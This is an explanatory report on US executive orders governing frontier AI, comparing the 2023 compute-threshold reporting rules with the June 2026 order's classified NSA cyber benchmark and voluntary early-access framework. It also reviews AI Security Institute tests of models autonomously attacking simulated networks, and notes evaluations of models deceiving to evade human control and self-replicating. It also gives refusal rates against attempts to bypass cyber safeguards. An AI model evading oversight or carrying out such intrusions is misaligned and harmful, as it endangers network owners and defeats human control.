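# The Case For and Against Early Federal Executive Action on Advanced AI

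## What an executive order can do about AI

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Since 2019, Presidents Donald Trump and Joe Biden have used such orders to set policy on artificial intelligence (AI), which US law defines as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Congress has not passed a general law on how companies may build or release AI. As the Colorado Legislative Council Staff noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for state lawmakers, executive orders have therefore supplied most of the national policy. A president can issue an order quickly, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly, and much of the dispute over early federal action on AI concerns these two facts.

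### Where an order gets its force

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. But courts accept them as part of the office, and presidents have issued them since George Washington. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide for legislators, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II or on a power that Congress has delegated.

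Most executive orders on domestic matters rely on a statute rather than the Constitution alone. AI policy has repeatedly turned to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and Biden used it in October 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models.

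The executive branch drafts executive orders internally. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, normally circulates a draft for comment, and Justice Department lawyers then check its legality. According to Richards, presidents have skipped these steps for significant orders without legal consequence. The president also does not have to invite public comment, although an agency usually must before issuing a regulation. The president therefore controls the timing. Trump called off the signing of an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026, and twelve days later signed a text that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described as nearly identical.

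### What an order can direct

An executive order mostly assigns work to officials. Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 directed the Secretary of Energy to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data into a single AI system for research, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* counts 150 requirements for federal bodies in Biden's order of 30 October 2023 (the 2023 order).

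The government is also a large customer, and a president can decide what it buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI* order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy large language models (systems that generate text in response to a request) only if their developers follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A company can still sell a different model to everyone else, so the pressure on it depends on how much it wants federal business.

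The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, its mission shifted toward standards, national security and competitiveness. A president can direct such a body to run new tests, but forcing a company to submit a model for testing is harder because it also requires legal power over the company.

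An executive order can use powers over companies that Congress has already granted. Biden used such a power to require the 2023 reports. A president can also tell the Commerce Department to tighten or relax export controls on advanced computer chips, because the department has statutory authority to license those exports.

Litigation needs no new statute either. In December 2025 Trump set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and tied certain federal funding to the absence of state laws that the administration considers onerous (*New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, from the law firm McDermott). Six months later he told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Another law firm, Linklaters (2026), pointed out that this instruction created no new offences.

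Finally, a president can ask companies to cooperate voluntarily. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (the June 2026 order), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to certain models. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the accord), a one-page voluntary pact on safety controls.

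### What an order cannot do

An executive order cannot give the president a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. The standard example is from 1952, when President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because no statute or constitutional provision authorised it.

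An executive order also cannot appropriate money. The White House made the June 2026 order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the order directs the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes can spare money for research on finding software flaws, rather than providing new funds. Critics have made the same point against Trump's July 2025 order on data centres, which calls for financial support for qualifying projects. The AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* urges Congress to use its control of federal spending to oversee any such investment.

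An executive order cannot bind the next president. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Revocation did not by itself undo everything agencies had already done, so a further order three days later, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, directed officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the 2023 order.

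An executive order's promises of restraint are no more durable than its requirements. The June 2026 order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models, but Linklaters warned developers that a president could revise or repeal that assurance at any time. Only Congress can make an order's contents permanent, by passing them as a statute or otherwise ratifying them. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on a power Congress delegated.

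A minor order of 29 September 2026 is subject to nearly all of these limits. Trump directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order does not change the law, and the new term takes the US Code's existing definition of AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress to consider.

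The order has no force outside the executive branch. California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not adopt the new name either. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms even on the websites of federal departments that were mostly complying.

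### Frontier models and who builds them

The main orders in dispute concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Because the definition is relative, a frontier model stops being one as stronger models appear.

Few companies can build an advanced AI model. The American developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI. All five signed the accord, as did Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also build advanced models, but an American president has far less power over them.

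The category of advanced AI keeps changing, which makes it hard to write into a rule, so officials have looked for something they can measure. The 2023 order used a compute threshold, which applies to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. The June 2026 order instead creates the category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, pass a threshold that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets through a classified process. A model that took enormous computing power to train but is poor at hacking could meet the first threshold but not the second. Because the NSA's process is classified, developers may not know precisely what triggers the designation until the government has made it, as Linklaters observed.

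### Three meanings of "early"

"Early" action can mean action before serious harm has occurred, before Congress has legislated, or before a developer releases a particular model. Action that is early in one of these senses is often not early in the others.

Biden signed the 2023 order before any catastrophe of the kind its drafters feared had occurred. But the order was late for models already on the market, since the public had been using ChatGPT for eleven months.

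Trump obtained the accord before Congress had passed any law on frontier models, but after a run of AI safety failures that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the most alarming yet.

The June 2026 order offers the government access to a covered frontier model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. The order's instructions to prosecutors on AI-assisted hacking rely on a computer-crime statute that Congress had already passed in the 1980s.

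The distinction between these meanings matters because an argument against one kind of early action may not apply to the others. Someone can believe the government knows too little to write lasting rules for AI and still want it to examine each powerful model before release. Someone else can think the harm is already clear but that only Congress may respond to it.

### Federal actions from 2019 to October 2026

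Trump's first AI order, in February 2019, launched the American AI Initiative. The Cincinnati Bar Association's *Keeping Up with the AI* describes the initiative as an expansion of federal research, workforce training and access to data. The administration's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, gives the dates of Trump's later orders up to June 2026 but omits Biden's. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) covers the most recent step, a federal task force to coordinate AI policy.

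| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | Trump launches the American AI Initiative |
| 3 December 2020 | Trump signs an order on trustworthy AI within the federal government |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the 2023 order (Executive Order 14110) |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders an AI action plan and a review of work done under the 2023 order |
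| 23 April 2025 | Trump signs an order on AI education for young people |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump announces the AI Action Plan and signs orders on AI purchasing, data-centre permits and AI exports |
| 30 September 2025 | Trump signs an order on AI in childhood cancer research |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
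| 21 May 2026 | Trump calls off the signing of a frontier AI order (the May 2026 draft) |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the June 2026 order (Executive Order 14409) |
| 5 June 2026 | The White House announces a directive on AI in national security agencies |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs the renaming order; company leaders sign the accord |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the task force |

### The dispute in outline

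Supporters of early action argue that AI gains dangerous abilities faster than Congress passes laws, so a president who waits for a statute may not act until after the damage is done.

Some opponents argue that officials do not yet know which dangers are real and will write rules for the wrong ones. Others worry that Chinese competitors can catch up while American developers go through government review. Some object that the Constitution leaves binding rules for private companies to Congress. Another objection is that a company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill cannot really refuse a programme the government calls voluntary. Critics of the largest AI companies add that those companies will help write rules whose compliance costs they can afford but smaller rivals cannot.

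## What the orders of 2023, 2025 and 2026 set out to do

The 2023 order made companies tell the government about their largest models. In January 2025 Trump cancelled it and made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. The June 2026 order addressed dangerous models again, but it relies on a classified test of hacking ability and on companies taking part voluntarily.

### The 2023 order

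Biden's order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), begins by describing AI's potential for "both promise and peril". It cites the speed of technical progress as the reason to act at once. The harms it lists include fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. Agencies had to follow eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and the others covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

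Only a small part of the order placed duties on the companies that build frontier models. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to impose reporting requirements, within 90 days, on any company developing or showing an intent to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform such tasks.

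The definition's examples of those tasks included making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others were automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws and using deception to evade human control. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching its dangerous abilities.

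A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights (the stored parameters needed to run a copy), and how it protected the runs and the weights from attack. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

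Section 4.2 set no safety standard for models and gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or block a release. A company whose tests went badly had to disclose the results and describe what it had done in response, but it could still sell the model.

The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who rented their computing power to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities. To authorize these rules, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency.

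Most of the other safety provisions called for guidance and research, but one was meant to lead to mandatory rules. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's voluntary advice on AI risk into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and officials were then to take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. The order also gave the Pentagon and Homeland Security 180 days to complete trials of AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software, which the June 2026 order pursued on a larger scale.

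### How the compute threshold worked

Because nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists, the 2023 order told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, the reporting rules applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

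A developer can estimate the total in advance with a rule of thumb:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens. The total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, which is 10% below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to 1.8 × 10^26, so the developer has to report. Training the original model on 17 trillion tokens would also put the total just over the threshold.

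Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not they had trained a model. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre whose machines shared a fast network. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the speed of one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, as 312 trillion operations per second, so a cluster would need about 320,000 of them to qualify. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the threshold for a single model, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because clusters do not sustain that maximum.

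### The dispute over measuring danger by computing power

The best-known criticism of this approach is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. She argued that the link between computing power and danger is poorly understood and keeps shifting, and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). If developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. It will also catch large models that pose little danger.

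Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy and that better algorithms weaken it over time. They defended it as a first filter. Compute is easy to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so small companies mostly stay outside the rules. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to closer examination, which should then determine what precautions a model needs. They judged that the 2023 order mostly used its threshold in this way.

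This is a good answer to the complaint about harmless large models, since a false alarm required some reporting from the developer but did not keep the product off the market. It answers the complaint about missed models less well, because a model the filter misses never gets the closer examination. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. They nonetheless advised against counting the compute spent on those improvements, partly because it is small and partly because developers repeat the process many times. By those estimates, the model in the example above could still be counted at 9 × 10^25 and perform like one well over the threshold.

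Later developments have strengthened this part of Hooker's case. Developers can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when it is used. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. The paper also acknowledged that a model at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, might not make good use of 100,000 times more computing power. A threshold that counted computing power at the time of use would depend on what each customer did with the model, which is much harder to monitor than a single training run.

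*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two more ways to stay below the compute threshold. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can produce comparable abilities with much less compute. The other is fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run.

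A fixed threshold also catches more models every year, because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Regulators could raise the threshold to concentrate on the largest models, or lower it because efficient training makes smaller ones more capable. Heim and Koessler saw reasons for both. The 2023 order left such adjustments to the Commerce Department, but did not last long enough to show whether the department would have kept the threshold useful.

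Compute thresholds still have defenders. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) called them a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to pick out models for scrutiny.

### Revocation and replacement in January 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office without giving a reason specific to AI. *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order. It criticised "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" across the government, with examples from diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy.

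The administration gave its reasons three days later in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It called the 2023 order dangerous and accused it of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It argued that the burden on companies developing and deploying AI would stifle innovation and threaten America's technological lead.

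The fact sheet named no company or model that the 2023 order had held back. The complaint seems overstated as a description of Section 4.2, because those duties applied only to very large projects and required only reporting. It better describes the order as a whole, which called for "rigorous regulation" to protect civil rights and included steps toward mandatory AI guidelines for critical infrastructure.

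The replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025), is about two pages long. It sets a US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also says that AI systems must be free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan for meeting these goals.

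Much of the remaining text is about undoing the old policy. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action under the 2023 order that stood in the way of the new one. Where that would take time, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government buys and manages AI.

The replacement order sets no threshold and requests no reports from developers. It mentions national security as a reason to lead in AI, but doesn't discuss what a dangerous model might do. The July 2025 action plan gave security more attention. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the plan made more than 90 recommendations, and its emphasis on cybersecurity and on using AI to defend critical infrastructure continued in the June 2026 order. In the December 2025 order, the administration directed its complaint about regulatory burdens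 at state AI laws.

### The June 2026 order and cyber defence

By the spring of 2026 the most capable models could find software flaws faster than defenders could repair them. The best known was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could discover thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Anthropic delayed general release and first gave a preview to 150 participants in cyber defence so they could fix flaws before attackers learned of them. The June 2026 order provides for a similar head start, with the government taking part.

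The 2026 order's opening section attributes America's lead in AI partly to the absence of "overly burdensome regulation", but also says that advanced AI raises new national security concerns that agencies must handle together. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contrasts this approach with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden saw more continuity. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, they pointed out that Biden had also obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers in 2023 to test their systems before release.

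Section 2 covers defending computer systems, and most of its deadlines were 30 days. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritise protecting their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, had to issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies and expand services that use AI for defence. It also had to help states, local governments and providers of essential services, including small banks, utilities and rural hospitals, get access to security tools. Those tools could include covered frontier models where appropriate.

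Section 2 also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Secretary of the Treasury. If many organisations use AI to scan the same popular program, they will duplicate one another's work and may overwhelm the program's maintainers with reports. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which need fixing first, and help distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised them to consider the risks before joining, since a court could order the disclosure of vulnerability data they had shared. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may offer some protection.

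### The classified benchmark

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to create a test for frontier models and a framework for voluntary cooperation. The deadline fell on 1 August 2026, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins.

The test of cyber capabilities is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring different models. The director of the NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The tasks and the threshold are classified, but the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

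Secrecy has some practical justification. A published test could show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But as Ropes & Gray noted, secrecy also removes the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. It prevents anyone without a security clearance from criticizing the NSA's threshold the way Hooker, an outside researcher, criticized the 10^26 figure in print.

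The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, and they already handle classified work, so they might be able to check the test while keeping it secret. The government would keep the final decision, and the extra step would require time and resources.

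Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, raised a different problem in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order does let the NSA designate a model without its developer's consent. But it does not give the agency power to demand a copy, so an unwilling developer's model would probably be hard to test until customers could use it. The fact sheet uses gentler language than the order, describing a benchmark against which "industry may assess their models".

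### Early access and the 30 days

The order requires the voluntary framework to let developers ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access. Their involvement is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not specify who qualifies as a trusted partner.

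Trump's executive order on frontier AI models, as the White House published it, counts the 30 days for government access back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", not to the public. Many accounts misstated this timing. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reported that government access would come 30 days before public release, and Breaking Defense also wrote of 30 days before publication.

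Under that wording, a covered frontier model can go first to the government and then to trusted partners before its public release. If a developer gives the government access on 1 September and uses the full 30 days, the trusted partners receive the model on 1 October. The order does not specify how long they have it before the public does, so public release could follow within days or after several months. Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer could agree to a shorter period. The May 2026 draft had envisaged 90 days.

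Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These matter to a developer because a leaked copy of an unreleased model could be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government.

Section 3 ends with a clause that prevents officials from using it to make companies get a licence, advance clearance or a permit before they build a new AI model or make it available to others. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. The order states elsewhere that it leaves agencies' powers under other laws intact.

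### What the finished framework covers

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended White House briefings.

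According to those people, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of their use. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

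Unlike the order's text, the reported definition excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves some of the strongest Chinese models out of the programme, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, since it depends on developers who want to cooperate with the US government. But a model's hacking ability does not depend on how its developer distributes it, so an open model could in principle score above the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework.

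The definition may be wider in other respects. "National security risks" could include weapons as well as hacking, and in August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Developers were still unsure in September what the term covered. One person familiar with the talks summed up the government's position as "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

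### The two designs compared

The January 2025 order placed no duties on frontier developers, so the useful comparison is between the 2023 and June 2026 orders.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations (10^23 for mainly biological data), or a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Performance above a classified threshold on a test of cyber capability |
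| Duty on companies | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | None; a developer may give access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Main agency | Commerce Department, with NIST writing guidance on tests | NSA for the designation; Treasury for the clearinghouse |
| Risk addressed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, within a wider programme on social harms | Cyberattacks |

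The June 2026 trigger avoids much of Hooker's objection, because the NSA tests for a dangerous ability directly. A small model that has gained hacking skills through distillation or fine-tuning can exceed a capability threshold even if it falls below a compute threshold. The result depends on whether the testers give the model as much computing time and as many tools as a determined attacker would. If they rush the test, a low score could be falsely reassuring.

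A capability test also comes later in a model's development. Under the 2023 order, the government would learn of a large model while its developer was still planning to train it, leaving months to prepare. The NSA can score a model only once a working version exists, and the officials running the framework have asked for nearly finished versions. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, defenders may have only the 30 days and whatever time the trusted partners receive.

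The change of agency affects who learns the results. NIST's guidance under the 2023 order was for developers in general, while the NSA's test stays secret. The June 2026 order does not mention CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, and gives NIST's director only a consulting role, on behalf of the Commerce Department. Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter noted that these reports came soon after the order (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

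The narrower scope leaves a gap. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would have met the 2023 order's definition but would not be a covered frontier model under the text of the June 2026 order. The reference to national security risks in the unpublished framework might still cover it, but a developer could not tell that from the order.

The orders also differ in what the government gets to see. The 2023 order required every developer above the threshold to report on tests it had run itself. The June 2026 order gives officials access to the model, but only if the developer agrees.

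Heim and Koessler had recommended using a compute threshold to identify models early, then capability tests to decide what precautions each one needs. The 2023 order had a compute threshold but relied on companies' own test results for the second step. The June 2026 order provides for government testing but doesn't require companies to report upcoming models to officials.

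## The argument that AI moves faster than Congress

Presidents Biden and Trump disagreed about most AI policy, but supporters of the 2023 order and of the June 2026 order gave much the same reason for not waiting for a statute. Their argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous abilities appear in AI models within months.
2. The harm from those abilities could be large and hard to reverse.
3. Congress cannot pass a law on that schedule.
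4. The executive branch already has powers and knowledge that would reduce the harm.

If all four are true, a president who waits for Congress accepts a risk that an order could have reduced. But all four have to be true of the same danger. Rapid progress in AI's hacking ability does not make it urgent to regulate AI in hiring, and an agency that understands hacking may know little about pathogens. Most of the recent evidence concerns hacking, so it supports the narrow June 2026 order better than the broad 2023 one.

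### How quickly hacking ability has grown

The most detailed public tests come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours.

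In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The next-best model averaged 16 steps. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system.

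With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. A more informative result is that a competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute concluded that the gains were not confined to one family of models (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

The institute then built harder ranges. It spent five months designing, building and securing the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a weakness for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to work out its own way in. On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had done so in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2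 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin gave the times and costs (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | | |
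| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Even the median cost would deter few attackers. The institute also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

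The institute has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows how Mythos would have done there in April. The cleanest comparison is between the three OpenAI models, which went from complete failure to complete success on the same range.

### What made the attack easier

Three conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make them refuse to help with hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concluded that the result does not mean anyone with the public version can break into a real company.

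The missing security team probably matters most, because a 15-hour attack gives alert defenders time to notice it and cut the intruder off. The setup error makes it harder to say how secure the network was, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

The safeguards matter a great deal for ordinary users but less for national security. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse roughly one request in twelve, and a determined attacker can keep trying, although OpenAI applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky. Someone who stole the model's weights could avoid that monitoring. A government preparing for theft, or for a similar model from a less careful developer, has good reason to test with the safeguards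 off.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller improvement. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These results also show rapid progress between two models from one developer, but they are a reason not to read too much into the perfect scores on Zero Energy.

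### Faster progress at Anthropic

The hacking tests compare existing models. How much models improve while Congress debates a bill depends on the speed of AI research, and developers now use AI to do much of that research.

Staff from the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

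If a bill takes 18 months from introduction to signature and models improve at twice the old rate, they will make what used to be three years' worth of progress before the bill is signed. At 1.3 times the old rate, they would make just under two years' worth, and at 3 times, four and a half years' worth. Even at the low estimate, lawmakers would be writing rules for models that will be out of date when the law takes effect.

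The estimate is uncertain. It relies partly on an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

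Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The evaluators added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

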